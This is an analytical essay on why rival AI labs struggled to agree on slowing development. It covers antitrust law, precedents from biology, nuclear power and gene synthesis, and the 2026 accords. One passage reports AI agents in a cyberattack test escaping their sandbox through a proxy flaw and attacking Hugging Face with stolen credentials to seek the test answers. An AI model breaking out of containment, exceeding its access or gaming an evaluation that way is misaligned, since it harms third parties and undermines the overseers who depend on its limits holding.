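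The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases under its own statute. State attorneys general can also sue, as can customers and competitors who have suffered a loss. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their damages. A sympathetic federal administration can't fully protect a lab because, as Felstead points out, states can sue when federal officials choose not to.

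The European equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a joint cap on training runs would limit technical development almost by definition.

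An agreement can be exempt from the European ban if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. A restrictive agreement that fails any of these conditions is void.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, explain that the European rules can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU, and that fines can be as high as 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. For Google's parent Alphabet, which had revenue of about $258 billion in 2021, the maximum would have been nearly $26 billion. Private claims can be larger than the fine. Hua and Belfield cite a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, which followed a European decision that had imposed no fine.

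### From incident reports to an agreed delay

Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies. Two are for the long term: the assist clause, from OpenAI's Charter, and the windfall clause, under which a company would share extraordinarily large profits from AI. The rest are ways to build trust sooner, including mutual monitoring, exchanges of information, common standards and mergers. Hua and Belfield concluded that companies could avoid serious legal problems if they structured their cooperation carefully.

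That conclusion is easier to accept for some kinds of cooperation than for others. The table lists four terms a restraint agreement might have included, from safest to riskiest.

| Conduct | Likely legal treatment | What adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Usually lawful | Mentioning release dates or training plans |
| Joint testing | Rule of reason, with some statutory protection in the US | Restricting each lab's other research |
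| Common safety standard | Usually rule of reason in the US; normally lawful in the EU if open and voluntary | Shutting out smaller rivals or making the standard compulsory |
| Agreed delay in building or releasing systems | Possibly illegal per se | Fixed dates, penalties and no joint project |

If OpenAI had found in 2021 that a certain phrase made its model ignore a safeguard, and had warned DeepMind, the nearest official guidance would have been a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the FTC. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the agencies thought that well-designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, because it is very different from sharing prices, output or business plans. In 2015, Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information by statute. A lawyer could have argued by analogy that OpenAI's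 warning was also acceptable, although officials did not have misbehaving language models in mind. But if OpenAI had added that it would delay its next release until March, it would have been sharing information about its output with a competitor.

The labs could have tested models jointly under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984. The act requires courts to judge research ventures under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government within 90 days of signing risk paying only actual damages rather than triple damages. DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, could have set up a venture to build a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

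But the Act generally does not protect agreements that restrict a partner's other research, unless the restriction is needed to guard the venture's secrets. The law firm Holland & Knight therefore calls the Act's protection partial. The Act could have protected the labs' joint work on building the test, but not a promise to stop training any model that failed it.

A shared safety standard carries more antitrust risk because companies can use it to keep out competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that antitrust law could apply to such vote-packing. A safety standard for language models that only Google could afford to meet would have invited a similar complaint.

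Under the European Commission's 2011 guidelines, a standard was less likely to breach competition law if anyone could take part in setting it, the procedure was transparent, everyone had access to the standard on fair terms, and companies remained free not to comply. The last condition weakens a restraint agreement, because labs get little reassurance from a standard their rivals may ignore. The deployment practices that OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published in 2022 were also voluntary.

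An agreed delay carries the most legal risk of the four because it looks like a limit on output. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, and greatest if they formally agree to pause. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend than a direct pact, but one lab's failed test would still hold up another lab's product.

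Felstead also notes that what makes a pause effective conflicts with what makes it lawful. Commitments, notices, verification and penalties all help to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. These are close to the four tests of a restraint agreement, so labs that made their promises firm enough to rely on would also have created evidence for an antitrust plaintiff.

### How authorities have treated safety arguments

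Even a joint safety programme can lead to an antitrust case. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association over their joint work on pollution-control equipment. The companies had shared patents on the equipment without charge since the 1950s. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing it, and to install it only on dates they all accepted. The carmakers denied wrongdoing and settled later that year, accepting a ban on such conduct.

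No court decided whether the carmakers had broken the law, so the settlement has limited weight as a precedent. The European Commission did rule on a similar case in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The ruling was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a limit to technical development, and all four AI labs existed by then.

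Unlike the carmakers, who held back equipment that protected the public, AI labs would have been holding back the source of the danger. That difference matters a great deal morally, but the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* makes it less helpful under American law than one might expect.

The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would encourage low prices and careless work, which would endanger the public. Without considering whether this was true, the court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. It added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

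A lab defending a joint pause would probably have had to make a very similar argument, since its main reason for the pause would be that competition makes AI development unsafe. It might have done better to argue that common rules help competition, for example by giving customers test results they can compare. That argument could justify shared tests, but it would be hard to extend to a six-month halt. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the agreement, but a cautious lawyer would not have relied on that.

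European law leaves more room for such benefits, but the Dutch chicken case suggests they may count for little. In 2013 Dutch supermarkets, farmers and poultry processors planned to stop selling ordinary chicken meat by 2020 and replace it with meat from birds raised in slightly better conditions. The Dutch competition authority found that shoppers were willing to pay 82 cents more per kilo for the improvements, which would cost them €1.46. In January 2015 it concluded that the plan would restrict competition without enough benefit to justify an exemption.

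The chickens' welfare counted only to the extent that shoppers were willing to pay for it. A similar approach to AI could leave out most of the people a delay protects. Suppose that a delay costs the labs' customers €200 million in lost use and avoids an expected harm of €5 billion, spread evenly over the public. If the customers make up 2 per cent of the public, they receive €100 million of that benefit. The delay would fail the test because the customers lose more than they gain, even though the total benefit is 25 times the cost.

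The authority returned to the subject in 2020 and found that supermarkets had introduced higher-welfare chicken without the agreement. But shoppers can see a welfare label and choose to pay for it, whereas nobody can buy protection from an AI catastrophe by choosing a more careful chatbot, so competition is less likely to solve that problem by itself.

### The assist clause

OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival that was close to building AGI raised little legal difficulty at first, because no other lab had agreed to anything. The difficulty would have come when OpenAI negotiated terms with the rival. Hua and Belfield observe that keeping such a promise might effectively require a company to shut down or fundamentally change its business. A leading competitor would then be leaving the market by agreement to strengthen another.

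The two labs could have tried to structure this as a merger and asked the authorities to approve it. But a difficult merger review can take a year or more, and the Charter's suggested trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Half of that time might have passed before the labs were allowed to combine.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. This was legally easy partly because OpenAI asked for nothing in return. If OpenAI and DeepMind had made such a promise to each other, it would have been better for safety but legally riskier, because it would have been an agreement between competitors.

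### The dispute of 2026

The legal question came up as soon as the labs started to discuss a slowdown. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs or at least enabled them. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei thought officials did not need to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

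Amodei's wider plan would have needed permission for companies to adopt limits on AI development, as well as to discuss them. Holland & Knight describes a step in which companies in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety checks before work on it continued. The companies might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

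Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman and Amodei could both have been right, because labs can discuss tests and security with fairly little risk, while an agreement on how fast to develop their products is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids.

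Current and former officials were mostly sceptical of an exemption, as their remarks collected on Mondaq show:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", which suggests he thought it would protect the big labs from newcomers.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety. He offered a meeting to any lab with a concern and alluded to the 2014 cybersecurity statement.
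- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already dealt with dangerous or untested products.
- Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that companies could deliver safe products without coordinating, and that legitimate work on safety and security needed no exemption.

None of these remarks assured the labs that they could agree to slow down. The scope of the request was also disputed. Amodei had asked for something narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Some smaller technology companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

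A promise from the administration would have given only partial protection. Agencies can say how they intend to use their powers, and judges may find that guidance persuasive, but only Congress can create an exemption that binds everyone.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in California. They argued that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and asked for triple damages and an injunction. Stan explains that they relied almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also cited Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

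The plaintiffs' lead lawyer told Huamani that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs did not claim that the safety concerns were fake, and he objected less to caution than to companies setting their own rules.

The plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let it split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The refusal was a procedural victory for the plaintiffs and is little evidence of whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

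Congress had not settled the matter either. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators, apparently including Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption's fate was still unclear in early December. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland), which was not about antitrust, reported that the final bill was not yet out and that leaders had agreed to attach three measures on chip exports to China.

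Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption. Guidance had more support, with several wanting the agencies to explain what labs could legally do. One worried that the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent officials from weighing safety against lost competition at all. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the respondents, so their answers are only a rough guide to expert opinion.

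By 30 November Amodei was asking for binding rules. Ya Libnan reports that his suggestions included a 60-to-90-day pause before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and a government power to block training or releases. Such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring, but none existed as of 2 December.

### Whether the law stopped the labs before 2023

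The 2026 lawsuit shows why a company's lawyers might have opposed a pact in 2018. Google's lawyers had particular reason to be careful. In 2010 Google and five other technology companies settled a government case over promises not to recruit one another's staff. Employees then sued, and in September 2015 a judge approved a $415 million settlement by Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe. Three months later OpenAI launched with researchers hired from Google. Google could compete for them with higher salaries, but it could hardly propose that the two companies agree not to recruit each other's staff.

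Between 2017 and 2019, the European Commission fined Google a total of more than €8 billion for abusing its market power. Those cases did not involve agreements with rivals, but they showed that regulators were watching the company closely. If Google had agreed with OpenAI to delay products, regulators could have used a record of that agreement as evidence against it.

OpenAI and Anthropic risked much less money than Google. If OpenAI's customers spent $30 million in 2022 and an agreed delay cost them a tenth of that in lost value, triple damages would be $9 million, less than 1 per cent of Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. Anthropic had no public product. Lawsuits are expensive and distracting even when the damages are small, and an investigation might have worried investors, but antitrust law explains the lack of an agreement between these two labs less well than it explains Google's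 caution.

American labs could also have sought guidance from the antitrust agencies. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they kept them in place until December 2024. The agencies said they would not normally challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent efforts had comparable resources, although this did not cover agreements that are illegal per se. A company could describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business-review letter stating whether the department intended to challenge it, or it could request an advisory opinion from the FTC.

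Antitrust officials could clear cooperation that served the public interest. In July 2020 the Justice Department told six drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about manufacturing capacity for Covid-19 antibody treatments. Because that plan was meant to increase supply, it would have been a poor precedent for a pause in AI development, which would have limited supply, but a better one for joint tests or warnings about dangerous behaviour.

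A letter would not have bound private plaintiffs or the states, but it could still have lowered the legal risk. If it had reduced the chance of a ten-point loss from 20 to 5 per cent, the expected loss c would have fallen from 2 to 0.5 and the trust threshold from 1 to 0.73. No AI lab is known to have sought clearance for a restraint agreement before 2023, let alone been refused. A lab may have asked informally, or its own lawyers may have advised against asking. Legal advice is usually confidential, so the public record could easily miss this.

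Lawyers can also deter cooperation that the law allows. A general counsel may be blamed for approving an illegal agreement, but probably not for preventing a useful one. Hua and Belfield thought that legal uncertainty alone could put companies off, and wrote in 2021 that the tension between AI cooperation and competition law was "underexplored". If antitrust law had been the main obstacle to serious negotiations, people working on AI cooperation would probably have studied it much earlier.

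In their emails, OpenAI's founders gave many reasons for competing with DeepMind, including fear of its leader and the belief that someone would build AGI anyway. Nobody in the messages discussed here said that a joint slowdown would be desirable but illegal. When several leaders did want to coordinate in 2026, they soon raised the legal problem in public and kept talking even though they had no antitrust exemption.

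Since 1961, the US Supreme Court has held that competitors can jointly lobby for a law without violating antitrust law, even if the law would restrict competition. DeepMind and OpenAI could therefore have asked Congress together to require outside testing or limit training runs, without first agreeing to restrict themselves. There is no public record that they did so before 2023, although Altman had promised in 2015 that OpenAI would support regulation.

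## Cases in which competitors did agree

Biologists, nuclear power companies and DNA manufacturers have agreed on safety precautions with their rivals, and AI companies have signed joint safety texts since 2023. An obstacle that AI labs faced before 2023 is a good candidate for what prevented an agreement if it was missing in these cases, and a weaker one if rivals overcame it.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

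In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. The US National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off such an experiment of his own, to lead a committee on the risks.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* saying that they were deferring two kinds of experiment and asking scientists around the world to do the same. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

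Scientists' voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre and replaced the pause with safety measures matched to the risk of each experiment. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, and there was no formal penalty for ignoring it. But scientists had little reason to cheat, because they earn credit by publishing, and a paper would have exposed the breach. No one is known to have broken the pause. An AI lab, by contrast, can train a model in secret and still profit from what it learns.

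The other obstacles were also weak. Berg's committee could name the experiments that worried it, which the AI labs could not do in 2018. The National Academy was a respected convener. Antitrust law hardly mattered, because the pause did not stop companies from selling anything. If anything, liability law favored restraint, because lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they could be liable if their experiments hurt someone.

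The biologists competed mostly for credit, and a few months' delay did each of them little harm if everyone waited. That had begun to change by 1976, when Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. The next year a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing a Harvard group to clone the rat insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the resulting clones and repeated the work with approved material, but the public learned of the lapse only months later. A single lapse is weak evidence, but it happened when the potential rewards were larger and researchers had something to gain from a few weeks' lead.

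### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, American nuclear utilities set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry programme of the kind a presidential commission had called for.

Every utility that ran a nuclear plant joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Members promised to work towards common standards for running plants and training staff, to accept inspections, and to share reports of accidents and near misses. INPO sends a team, including staff from other utilities, to each plant about every two years. It grades the plant and shares the results with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. A bad grade is embarrassing and can raise the plant's insurance premium.

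Even these penalties were sometimes too weak. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's president resigned in early 1988. Peer pressure seems to have worked best once a regulator had shown that it would act.

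One company's accident at Three Mile Island had hurt all the utilities. The regulator granted no new operating licences for almost a year, and the plant's undamaged reactor stayed shut until 1985. Most utilities also had a monopoly in their own area, so one that spent more on training would not lose customers to one that spent less.

In the two-lab game, if weaker competition raises the payoff from being careful alone (S) from 0 to 2 and lowers the payoff from being careless while the other lab is careful (T) from 8 to 6, the trust threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.33. If the accident also lowers the payoff when both labs are careless (P) from 4 to 2, the threshold falls to zero.

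Weak competition also made inspection easier. A utility could let a competitor's engineer into its control room without revealing secrets that would lose it business. When AI labs admitted outside evaluators in 2026, much of the negotiation was about protecting such secrets.

INPO's members agreed on how to run reactors but never promised to build fewer of them or generate less electricity. The institute is therefore a good precedent for common safety standards but a poor one for slowing down.

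### The gene-synthesis consortium

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, and a customer could in principle use it to assemble a dangerous virus. In 2006 The Guardian drew attention to the problem by buying a short, harmless stretch of smallpox DNA and having it delivered to a house in London. Some companies already checked their orders, but a customer refused by one company could try another.

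In November 2009 five companies launched the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. By their own estimate they had about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. They promised to compare every gene order with databases of dangerous organisms, check who the customer was, keep records for at least eight years and refuse suspicious orders.

The companies organised this themselves, though the US government was preparing guidance on the same subject. They had argued about how strict to be. A group of mostly German firms had been drafting a code under which a human expert would look at suspicious matches. In the summer of 2009 two larger companies proposed a cheaper check using only software, but the consortium they helped to found ended up including expert review. The stricter firms got an agreement even though they evidently faced some risk that a laxer rival would set the standard.

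The agreement was weak on checking compliance. At first each member mostly policed itself, although anyone could place a test order. In an FBI-approved test reported in 2024, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Not all of these suppliers belonged to the consortium, and the researchers had tried hard to evade screening. Still, the result suggests that an agreement can last for years without working very well.

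The companies could accept imperfect checks because few customers want pathogen DNA. A company lost little business by refusing those customers, and a rival that cheated gained little. An AI lab that delays its main product gives up much more. Screening also left the DNA companies free to lower prices and sell as much ordinary DNA as they liked, which kept the antitrust risk low.

### The commitments of 2023

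By mid-2023 ChatGPT had made AI a political issue. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 21 July President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House published their promises in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

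The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased models from theft. They also agreed to let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems could and could not do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change. The promises about particular models applied mainly to systems more powerful than those already on the market.

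The commitments did not limit how quickly companies could develop or release models. Testing can delay a release, but the text did not say how long testing should last or what result would stop a launch. A company could test a model for a week, find a serious problem, publish a description of it and still release the model. Companies could also train the next system while testing the last one. Google launched Gemini that December, and Anthropic launched Claude 3 the following March. Neither company is known to have changed its schedule because of the commitments.

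The text had no penalties, and compliance varied. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the signatories on public evidence that they had kept their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average was 53 per cent overall and 17 per cent for protecting models from theft. These scores may be too low, since a company has good reason not to publish details of its security, but they do show how little a rival could confirm from public evidence.

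Eight more companies signed on to the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to sixteen (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

Five days after the White House meeting, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research, identify good practices and share information with governments and one another. Its members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The labs could therefore create a common body quickly once they wanted one, but they gave it no power over their training or releases.

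A commitment made in May 2024 came closer to restraint. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But the promises were in effect unilateral, because each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models, and no company's promise depended on the others keeping theirs.

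### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a system can exploit software flaws. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents, roughly 95 per cent of them on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the agents got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in a cache proxy, a program that stores copies of downloaded files, and then gaining enough privileges to reach a machine with internet access. They concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. Hundreds of them attacked its systems, using stolen credentials among other methods. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained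 the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own test had caused it.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Altman calling it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". OpenAI paused some training and work on its next model, Astra. The pause was fairly short, since the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September.

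A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published their letter on pacing. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

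The signatories agreed much more widely on the need for mechanisms to slow AI development than on when to use them. According to The Decoder, one Google employee thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a planned approach was better than a panicked one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to the company Thinking Machines, preferred that labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

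The attack probably made the letter more persuasive, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Organising so many people across rival companies takes time, and Anthropic had already called in June for a way to verify a slowdown.

Axios calls the labs' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally be an assurance game, because the letter does not address whether a lab would keep racing after its rivals slowed down.

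By September some people in the labs were describing the danger as immediate. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Both statements appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In the 2022 survey, machine learning researchers had given a median probability of 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome, with no time limit.

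### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that the labs also had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer.

He proposed three steps:

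1. Each lab would admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to development.
3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, would agree on limits with inspections to verify compliance.

The plan's first step, admitting evaluators, needs the least trust because a lab can do it alone. What the evaluators find could then give rivals a reason to accept limits. Only the second and third steps would restrain the speed of development, but both need rivals' consent and probably some legal protection. The third also needs cooperation between the United States and China. Axios quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying a few days before the essay appeared that "the Chinese won't pause".

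Altman and Musk supported the essay the same day. Their replies showed that the heads of rival labs were willing to endorse pacing publicly, at a time when each could expect the others to do so. None of the replies set a limit on training.

### Talks between three labs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun talking before the essay appeared. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that a working group from the three companies had met several times since July to discuss a common standards body. OpenAI confirmed the project on 15 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the model was the American self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers and investment firms.

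That model is stronger than a discussion forum because the brokers' organisation can fine its members or expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. The AI companies had less government support. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. Business Today reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff the body would have to form without the government leading it.

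The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how labs should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or who would have to join. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027.

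These functions would help with two of the obstacles. Accredited auditors applying one standard to every member could make labs' claims easier to compare, and a permanent staff could collect signatures and monitor promises. Nothing in the reported plan would cap training or set a minimum time between models, but it would give the companies a place to agree on such limits later.

### The White House accord

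On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains its four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

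The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't say how to choose an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone will publish the results. If a board committee received a report that a model was dangerous, it could comply by overseeing repairs while training continued. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

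Meta and Nvidia signed the accord even though Zuckerberg and Huang had resisted a new oversight body. They may have changed their minds, but more likely the accord required little that they objected to. An invitation from the president also made refusal awkward. The president was able to bring everyone together, but the resulting accord set no limit on the pace of AI development.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the signatories agreed on at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company was to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its controls. Minimum internal standards were to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies would aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. The dates made the accord easier to check, because whether a company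 has an auditor on 31 December is a yes-or-no question. The accord still left open how good the auditor or the controls had to be.

### What had been agreed by December

By early December 2026 the companies had jointly accepted the accord and its timetable, and had planned a standards body but not yet created it. OpenAI and Anthropic had each admitted some outside evaluators, on different terms. No public agreement limited how fast any lab could train or improve its models.

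The slowing that did occur came from individual companies or the government. Anthropic had postponed training its next model and was also testing a 14-day wait. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), during those two weeks the company will not use a newly trained frontier model for research that makes the next generation more capable, but can use it for safety work. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

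The 14-day rule slows research, but probably not by much, because researchers can continue with the previous model. If the new model would make them 25 per cent faster, 14 days of work at the old speed would equal 11.2 days at the new one, so the company would lose 2.8 days. It would lose 12 days with a 60-day wait and 18 with a 90-day wait. The 25 per cent is only an illustration, and the loss would be larger if the new model sped up research more.

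The government had been more forceful, though not as part of any agreement. Nolan reports that export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures limited access to finished models and applied to one company at a time, so they did little to assure a lab that its rivals were training more slowly.

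Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept launching frontier models after September, saying that they meant to slow the pace, not stop. This is consistent with what they had proposed, but it means that an outsider can't easily tell a lab that has slowed a little from one that hasn't slowed at all.

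On 30 November, according to Ya Libnan, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. These ideas would restrain development if they were made binding, but nobody had done so.

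### What the comparison supports

The table compares the five main cases. An obstacle counts as absent if it was too weak to prevent the agreement the parties made.

| Case | Main promise | Convener | Check on compliance | Obstacles largely absent | Limits speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Defer two kinds of experiment | National Academy of Sciences | Publication would expose a breach | All six | Yes, for about seven months |
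| INPO, from 1979 | Meet common operating standards | The utilities, under government pressure | Regular inspections | All six | No |
| Gene-synthesis consortium, from 2009 | Screen orders and customers | The companies | Mostly self-policing | All but the difficulty of checking | No |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test, protect and report on models | White House | Mostly the companies' own statements | Low urgency, no convener | No |
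| White House accord, 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | White House | Auditors chosen by the companies | Low urgency, no convener | No |

In four of the five cases, rivals agreed to take precautions while they carried on with their main work. Only the biologists paused some of their main work, and they did so briefly, before there was much money in it, in a field where a breach would have been hard to hide. This supports the explanations that rivals want to win and that compliance is hard to check, at least as reasons why AI labs have not agreed to slow down.

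Low urgency looks more like a reason nobody started. All five agreements followed something that made the danger easier to see, such as the accident at Three Mile Island or the release of ChatGPT. But people in the labs were far more alarmed in 2026 than in 2018, and the labs still had not agreed on a joint limit on speed. The lack of a convener seems less important, because the utilities and the DNA companies created their own bodies, while the White House convened AI companies twice and obtained only modest terms.

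The effect of antitrust law is harder to judge. The companies had little to fear from it when they agreed on audits, but much more when they discussed a slowdown. Eleven days before the accord, customers had sued four of them over an alleged slowdown pact. A cautious lawyer would have kept a slowdown out of the text, but so would an executive who wanted to stay ahead or doubted that a rival's training could be checked, so the text doesn't show whether antitrust law was the reason.

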